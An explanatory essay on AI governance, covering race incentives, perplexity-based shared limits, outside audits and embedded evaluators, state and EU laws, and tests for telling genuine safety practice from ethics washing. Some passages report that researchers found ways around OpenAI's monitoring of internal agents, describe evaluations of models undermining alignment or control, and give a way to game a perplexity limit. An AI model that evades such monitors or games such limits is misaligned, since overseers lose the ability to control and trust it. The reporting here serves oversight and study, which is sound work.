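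The middle column below shows invented payoffs of that kind for one of two competing companies. The right-hand column shows the same payoffs with 2 subtracted whenever either company races, to represent a danger that hurts both companies no matter which one causes it.

| What happens | Payoff without shared danger | Payoff with shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 |
| The company races alone | 4 | 2 |
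| Both race | 1 | −1 |
| The company slows down alone | 0 | −2 |

Without the shared danger, racing is better for the company whether its rival slows down (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). With the danger, slowing down is better if the rival also slows down (3 against 2), but racing is still better if the rival races (−1 against −2). The company no longer has a reason to race when its rival slows down, but it needs to be confident that the rival will keep doing so.

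The column that better matches reality depends on how bad executives think the danger is. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". Executives who believe that are in the right-hand column, and should put more effort into making slowdowns visible to rivals than into getting ahead.

The argument is also weak because a delay need not be a surrender. A company with a six-month lead loses only part of it by waiting a month, and OpenAI stayed competitive after its pauses. Nearly every laboratory can call its rivals less careful, so if the argument were enough by itself, it would justify every release by every company. An executive who relies on it should at least have to name the rival, as with a contested sale.

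The argument is strongest when rivals are close and a lost lead would be hard to win back, which is how the leading laboratories describe their situation. That is a good reason for limits that apply to all of them.

### Limits shared across companies

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Government involvement would also solve a legal problem, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing among themselves to restrict what they produce.

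In November Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based partly on a score called perplexity, and not cross each one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future.

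Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Lower perplexity means better predictions. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 20, its perplexity is 20. If that probability rises to 1 in 10, its perplexity falls to 10. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which falls from about 3.0 to 2.3 in this example.

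Models predict fragments of text called tokens, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a page into 1,000 tokens with a perplexity of 16, and another splits it into 2,000 with a perplexity of 4. They predict the page equally well, because 16¹⁰⁰⁰ equals 4²⁰⁰⁰, even though the second model's lower perplexity makes it look far better. Measuring per character would fix this problem, but not the differences in data and training methods that Mowshowitz (2026) also mentions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

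A more serious weakness is that the score doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz found little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity set at GPT-4's level would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

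Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, with the aim of avoiding AI that improves itself without human oversight. But he argued that limiting loss alone would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems.

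In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an example of how a company could game a limit on pre-training perplexity. It could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still think a limit would be useful alongside other measures, and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

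OpenAI's proposal is incomplete as a commitment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't. Critics also have reason to compare OpenAI's words with its leaders' political spending, since Fortune (2026) reported in April that Brockman was a leading donor to Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies the AI industry favours.

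Publishing the figures was nevertheless a real step, because it gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, as Pachocki acknowledged, although a graph of rapid progress may also please investors. Within two weeks a rival had published its own figures. This is modest evidence against the claim that unilateral steps achieve nothing, and both companies gave up far less by publishing than they would have with a 30-day delay.

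## What outside auditors and regulators can verify

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how well their models predict text, but readers cannot check them. A shared limit on AI development would need better evidence, because each company would want to know that its rivals were complying. Four kinds of outside check are in use, and they differ in who pays, what the checker sees and who decides what is made public.

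| | Certificate | Test of a finished model | Review of a risk report | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company | The company, donors or taxpayers | Donors, in METR's case | Donors, in some recent cases |
| Access | Documents, records and staff | The model, for a limited time | The report, sometimes with private material | Internal systems, records and staff |
| Who publishes | The company displays the certificate | The company, the tester or both | The reviewer | The evaluator |
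| Who can redact | The company, which usually keeps the audit report private | Depends on the contract | The company | The company, within agreed limits |
| What it can establish | Staff follow a procedure | How the model behaved in the tests | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Whether the company's claims match its internal evidence |

### Certifying a management system

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines a company uses to control its AI work. ISO writes the standard but doesn't certify companies. A company seeking certification hires a certification body, which first reviews the company's documents, then interviews staff and samples records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

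An auditor of the invented company with the health chatbot could confirm that a procedure for harm assessments exists, that a named person signs each one, and that staff completed the assessments the auditor sampled. The auditor would not grade the chatbot's answers. The standard, like the frameworks for harm assessment, lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon hold certificates for some of their services, and Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. Nobody could have foreseen this from the certificate, because the standard covers how a company manages its commitments, not which commitments it makes.

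The company chooses and pays the certification body, which therefore has a reason to be lenient. Accreditation bodies reduce this problem by checking the certifiers, and in 2025 ISO published another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for firms that carry out these audits. Customers should still check what a certificate covers, because one for a cloud service doesn't cover the company's other products.

### Testing a finished model

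Outside testers examine the product itself. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had given testers early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. The testers included METR, government institutes in Britain and the United States, and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. For GPT-5, OpenAI lists outside tests of deception, hacking, long autonomous tasks and planning laboratory work.

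These testers use their own methods, so they can expose an exaggerated claim. But the company decides which version they can test and for how long. It reported their findings on o3 in its own documents only "where possible and relevant". METR also publishes separate summaries, and its *Updates* lists one for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and one for Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

Testing just before launch comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before outside testers see it. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testers can't examine if they have access only to the model. Apollo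 had an interest in this conclusion because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote the paper, but the incident supports its argument.

### Reviewing a company's own risk report

A reviewer can ask whether the evidence in a company's risk report supports its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

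METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not the argument for it. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because its own tests had since shown that the model was incapable of such research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. A company can't count on later evidence to support its conclusion about its next model.

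In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the reviewers' best guess was that catastrophic risk from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

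A safety case that rests on limited capability weakens as models improve, so this conclusion may not hold for Anthropic's later models.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but had little way to check its facts. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. But a veto can mislead the public even if the company rarely uses it, because outsiders see only the reviews it didn't block. Since this review was so critical, its publication is some evidence that Anthropic was not using its veto to hide criticism.

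METR had access to the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The public and private versions also differed on how much AI had sped up research. Anthropic's public report from August acknowledged a large speed-up but put it at less than double. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was only slightly under two, and that the company conceded "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". Anthropic also said the central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but left open whether Anthropic had already crossed its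 threshold. The public wording was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close Anthropic thought it was to that threshold.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms for embedded evaluators

An evaluator embedded in a company doesn't have to rely on what the company chooses to report. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI.

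Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. The team's six members received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

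OpenAI divided the work among Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave. OpenAI named the four organisations on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects most of the terms. Apollo Research published its own account in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce published one in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

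| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Its own findings, with narrow redactions and no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them | Selected models and records, for six people over four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
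| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, training records and monitoring records from that run | Its own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A few models, their raw reasoning and selected tests, for six weeks | Its own report, but no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
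| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Work with OpenAI's researchers, using Goodfire's tools | Findings as the work progresses; mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's terms are narrower than what Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

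If an engineer tells Apollo that a safety monitor was switched off for a week, the rules on conversations let Apollo publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, such as a log. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. That is a real safeguard against OpenAI's silence, but the engineer may also stay silent, since OpenAI has just dismissed three safety researchers, including METR's technical contact.

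Transluce is barred from publishing results about internal-only models. This is a more serious restriction, because Apollo thinks some of the worst risks arise before a model is released. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will get the full findings, so at least some directors will see them. Transluce can also say publicly what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions.

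Goodfire's role is closer to engineering help than to auditing. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not treat it as an independent assessment of them.

### How independent the evaluators are

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment of research acceleration, although it used Anthropic's models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI is covering its computing costs. METR raised funding commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need fees from the companies it assesses, but it does need their permission.

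Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where living with or dating someone at the audited firm would generally count as a conflict of interest.

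Using several evaluators with different funders and friends would reduce the problem of social ties. Evaluators' lack of authority is harder to fix. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers. American banks pay fees that fund one of their main federal regulators, yet they can't dismiss its examiners. Anthropic and OpenAI can decide not to renew their agreements, so an evaluator that wants to return has a reason to avoid displeasing them.

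Even so, voluntary access has exposed faults. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for ways around OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found several new ones. They also learned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the work began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

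Preparing for an outside check can also reveal incidents a company has missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff gathering transcripts to share with METR found a set that their first search had missed. Those transcripts contained the fourth of the company's hacking incidents, and Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts.

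### A finding that outsiders cannot check

METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research shows that outside auditors with deep access can establish a lot, though little of what they learn may reach the public. Over eleven weeks ending in late October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside the company, according to Bot Mutiny. They held about 15 interviews and studied private data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

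METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Overall, it judged that the rate had about doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Although access removed much of the secrecy around Anthropic's research, METR still could not say with confidence whether the rate was more or less than twice the earlier one.

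The public can't examine most of the reasons for that judgement. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that its findings depended on redacted evidence, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

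A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. On December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help others do it. Evaluators are also targets for theft, and METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But the redactions leave the public with METR's testimony and little means of testing it. Anthropic could let a second evaluator repeat the analysis on the same evidence, or show the full report in confidence to a government body. It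 could also promise to publish each redacted passage after, say, two years, when the information would be less useful to a rival.

### Laws that hold companies to their own words

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, makes some of a company's published promises legally binding. It applies most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance.

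Under California's SB 53, a company can face a penalty for breaking rules it wrote itself. But a vague framework is easy to follow, and a company can weaken a strict one if it explains why. It can also keep its voluntary promises separate from its legal ones. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, so breaking a promise in the policy doesn't automatically violate SB 53.

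The law does not require outside audits. Companies must disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but they may lawfully use none. They may redact trade secrets and security information if they describe what they removed, explain why and keep the unredacted version for five years. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than Anthropic's average revenue for eight minutes in the third quarter.

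New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties. It gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce serious risks. Signing the EU's voluntary code of practice gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. Signatories to the code's safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each such model. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter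 and Meta refused to sign.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has also had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For Anthropic, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate of revenue. The Commission could see what METR saw without the company's permission, though much of what it learned would probably stay confidential.

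### The White House accord

The US federal government has so far relied on companies' promises. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. On December 3, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

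All of this is voluntary, including the deadlines. A company that ignored one would break a public promise but not a law, although a regulator might argue that falsely claiming to have met it deceived customers. The order of the deadlines is awkward because the companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Outsiders can easily check whether each company has named an auditor by the end of December, but it will be much harder to find out what the auditor can see, publish and refuse to approve.

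### How employers met an audit law on paper

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires audits of software that substantially helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

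The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest one. If a tool selects 50% of men and 25% of women, the ratio for women is 0.5. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city set no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might still be sued under other discrimination laws.

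The city also lets auditors pool data from several employers. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women at one employer, and 100 of 200 men and 50 of 200 women at a smaller one. Together, the employers select 600 of 1,200 men and 550 of 1,200 women, a ratio of about 0.92. The smaller employer can publish that ratio even though its own is 0.5.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used software the law covered, and others could exempt themselves by deciding that a manager's judgement counted for more than the tool's score. An outsider couldn't tell these employers from those ignoring the law, which is the problem the paper's title refers to.

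Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 people with experience of the audits. The law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so companies and auditors largely settled those questions themselves. Auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed from the firms that made the software.

The city's enforcement did little to correct this. It relied mainly on complaints, but candidates can't easily complain about software they don't know an employer is using. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17.

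## Telling genuine practice from performance

When an employer in New York publishes a bias audit padded with other firms' data, job applicants can't tell from the page whether the employer is trying to mislead them or whether its managers bought the audit because the law required one, put it on the website and never read it.

Padding the audit to look fair would be ethics washing, which Carnegie Council, a nonprofit that works on ethics in international affairs, describes as "feigning ethical consideration". Buying an audit and ignoring it is decoupling, a gap between an organisation's formal policies and its daily work. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who described decoupling in 1977, argued that organisations adopt the policies outsiders expect, then let staff carry on much as before because following every policy would get in the way of the work. This can happen without anyone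 lying, as when a director sincerely supports the fairness policy she signs but an engineer working to a deadline has never read it.

Misleading the public and failing to follow a policy are separate problems. A company that presents a rule as a sacrifice when it gives up nothing by following it creates a false impression, even if it never breaks the rule. A company with a strict policy that nobody follows has misled no outsider if it never mentioned the policy in public. The two problems also need different remedies. Fines and bad publicity can discourage a company from misleading people, but they do little for sincere managers whose staff lack the time or authority to follow the policy.

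### Google's nine-day council

On March 26, 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider difficult questions under its AI principles, such as facial recognition. The members were unpaid, would meet four times a year and could only make recommendations, which Google's developers were free to ignore. Google dissolved the council nine days later, after employees and outsiders objected to its membership.

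*How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (2025), an article in the Canadian Journal of Philosophy, uses the council as an example of an ethics office that exists only for show. It judges companies by their behaviour because outsiders can't observe what leaders intend. On this view, a company is ethics washing if it signals a commitment to ethics but doesn't act accordingly. The article argues that an ethics office is merely symbolic unless it has the power to constrain other departments, however wise or well-meaning its members are. Outsiders can therefore tell whether an office is for show by finding out whether it has that power.

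The article takes its account of power from a 1971 theory of how departments gain influence. A department has power if it helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, if nobody else could easily do its job, and if it is central, meaning that other departments' work depends on it and would soon suffer without it. Google's council was not central, and its disappearance interrupted no one's work.

An ethics office whose job includes saying no will find it hard to meet the requirement of centrality, because a company that removes its release gate gets its products out sooner. The office becomes indispensable only when others would act against the company for not having one. The article lists customers who would buy elsewhere, governments that would impose penalties, and investors or hard-to-replace staff who would leave. The office may therefore lose its power when those people lose interest.

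A company can also have a powerful ethics office and still be ethics washing. The office may be too small for the company it oversees, or it may stop enforcing the rules when a deadline is close. In the worst case, it protects research subjects carefully while helping to hide misconduct elsewhere. The article therefore suggests asking what budget and staff the office has, whether it can refuse a project, and whether it has ever done so.

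Google's council is better evidence of weak design than of bad faith. The company dissolved it before it could give any advice, so nobody knows whether Google would have listened.

### The case against dismissing everything

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned against the opposite mistake of dismissing ethics itself as a distraction from law and politics, as some critics had begun to do after watching companies misuse its language. Bietti replied that moral reasoning has value beyond the use companies make of it. Critics need it themselves to say what a company has done wrong and what a better law should protect.

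If critics call every ethics programme a sham, a company gains no trust by running a good one, and employees who want one lose an argument for it. A promise made for show can also be useful later, because staff, journalists and sometimes courts can hold the company to it. Even the article on symbolic offices accepts that a powerless office might do some good, for example by putting up posters that make a researcher think of a harm she had overlooked.

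### Scoring companies

Researchers have tried to separate good programmes from bad ones by scoring them. In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on subjects such as outside testing and security, and 16 companies had signed by the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording. A company earned a point for each indicator that public documents showed it had met. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

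A zero for security means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of it. The weights may still be well protected, since companies have some reason to keep their security measures private. Scores can also be too generous. A company that publishes a few safety papers might earn the same point for advancing AI safety research as one that spends a tenth of its budget on it. Anthropic's page on how it meets its voluntary commitments lists outside testing by British and American government institutes and by METR. This is useful information, but the testing would earn the same credit whether it had delayed a release or nobody had acted on the results.

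The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, relies more on expert judgement. The institute used 37 indicators to collect evidence on nine companies up to June 3, drawing on public documents, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the results overall and in two of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers companies' plans and research for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

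| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

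Each of the top three companies got its best grade for information sharing, where some of the credit is easy to earn. The ten indicators in that area include answering the institute's own survey and endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. But the companies would rank in the same order without the information-sharing grade. Anthropic's six letter grades average 2.55, OpenAI's 2.10 and Google DeepMind's 1.95, slightly below the published scores because letters are rounded. Without that grade, the averages fall to 2.40, 1.98 and 1.80.

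The experts also considered conduct, criticising the leading companies for weakening their promises to pause and Anthropic for some of its military work. But facts about conduct can be hard to get, even for the company, and without them a panel can grade conduct far less confidently than a published policy. According to the institute, when reporters pressed Dario Amodei on Anthropic's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the company's system.

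### Seven tests

An overall score also hides differences between a company's practices, since one may be serious and another mostly for show. Seven questions can help an outsider judge a single practice.

| Test | Evidence that would satisfy it | How a company could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the promise specific? | A dated text that says who will do what, by when, and what counts as failure | Being exact about trivial duties and vague about important ones |
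| Did it change a decision? | Records from before the decision that show what the company would otherwise have done | "Cancelling" a product it had already given up on |
| Did it cost something? | Figures for the revenue, time or computing power it gave up | Calling a loss a sacrifice when it would have happened anyway |
| Could someone say no? | A named person who has stopped something that management wanted | Letting reviewers reject only minor products |
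| Did the company disclose facts against its interest? | A serious failure that it published before anyone else found it | Confessing small faults, or dangers that make the product sound impressive |
| Could an outsider check? | Access to the records for someone free to publish a critical finding | Choosing a friendly evaluator, or redacting the important evidence |
| Did it survive pressure? | The same promise in force after a rival, a customer or a deadline made it expensive | Keeping the promise's name and changing its definitions |

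Evidence is useful only to the extent that an unserious company is less likely to produce it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is serious. If 99% of serious companies publish AI principles and 95% of unserious ones do too, finding a set of principles raises that chance to only 51%. If 80% of serious companies can point to a product that their reviewers stopped, but only 20% of unserious ones can, a stopped product raises it to 80%. (These percentages are invented.)

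A test loses value when companies learn to pass it. If 60% of unserious companies staged a cancellation, the same evidence would raise the chance that a company is serious to only 57%. Records made at the time, such as reviewers' original notes, are therefore much better evidence than a story the company tells afterwards.

Whether a practice survives pressure is probably the hardest test to fake, because a company can't easily choose when the pressure comes. But the result may take years, and a hospital choosing a supplier this month can't wait. Passing once also doesn't show that a practice will survive the next pressure. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reported critics' view that selling shares to the public would put a new strain on Anthropic's commitment to safety.

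### Three practices judged by the tests

Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models lasted from September 2023 to February 2026. It was fairly specific, apart from an exception in a footnote. The wider policy changed decisions and took real work, since the company built safeguards against biological weapons that it might otherwise have built more slowly. But there is no public sign that the promise ever made Anthropic pause. The board had to approve changes to the policy, and it approved the one that removed the promise. Mowshowitz complained that the new version had no required check before release. Anthropic admitted, against its interest, that it could not meet the highest security requirements alone. Outsiders could also compare the old and new wording.

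The promise failed the test of pressure because Anthropic dropped it just as keeping it looked likely to become expensive. The Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally.

OpenAI's postponement of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 shows almost the opposite pattern. OpenAI did not say exactly what "bar" the model had failed to meet, so the decision does poorly on specificity. But it clearly changed what the company released, and OpenAI must have given something up by making it. The reason OpenAI gave was also unflattering to its model.

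It is less clear that anyone could have said no against the leaders' wishes. The leaders can overrule OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a power the Future of Life Institute wants removed, so the delay may show only that they agreed with their safety staff this time. Outsiders could confirm the delay far more easily than the reason for it. Without a published standard, they can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, met the company's standard or whether the company lowered it.

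Google's practice of not penalising what its models write in their reasoning is specific enough that a breach can be identified, and Google accidentally breached it in one small training run. This was decoupling, a gap between policy and conduct, but there was no sign of deceit. Google then published the embarrassing results, which is good evidence of candour.

The practice does less well on the other tests. Google has not shown that the finding changed a decision or that the company gives up much by following the practice. Researchers could repeat the experiment on an open model, but they can't check Google's other training runs. The Future of Life Institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' agreement. The practice would face the test of pressure if penalising the reasoning made a model look safer or sell better.

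Giving each practice a mark out of seven would be a mistake, because a promise can pass the first six tests and still fail at its main purpose if the company drops it when it becomes expensive. A decision to delay a release may also be useful even if it did not begin with a written promise.

### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), which also reports that the share sale raised a record sum of more than $81 billion.

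The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes a disconnect between Anthropic's branding and its conduct. The signatories accuse the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of using its image as a safety company to attract investors and staff, quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. The introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but singles out Anthropic because of how the company portrays itself.

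The signatories want very different things. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, while Holly Elmore runs the American branch of a campaign to pause it. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Mary Rasenberger heads the Authors Guild, which represents writers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but share a fear of a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). The mix of signatories is evidence that people in more than one camp distrust Anthropic. It also helps to explain why the statement never defines a safe AI company, since Verdon and Elmore are unlikely to accept the same definition.

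Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, signed four months after the institute gave Anthropic the highest grade of the nine companies it assessed. David Krueger, one of the seven experts on the grading panel, also signed. Signing was consistent with the grades because ranking first did not mean Anthropic was safe. It got a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety.

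Some signatories have ties to xAI, a rival. Igor Babuschkin co-founded it, and Hendrycks has advised it. These ties are a reason to check the signatories' claims, most of which concern public documents.

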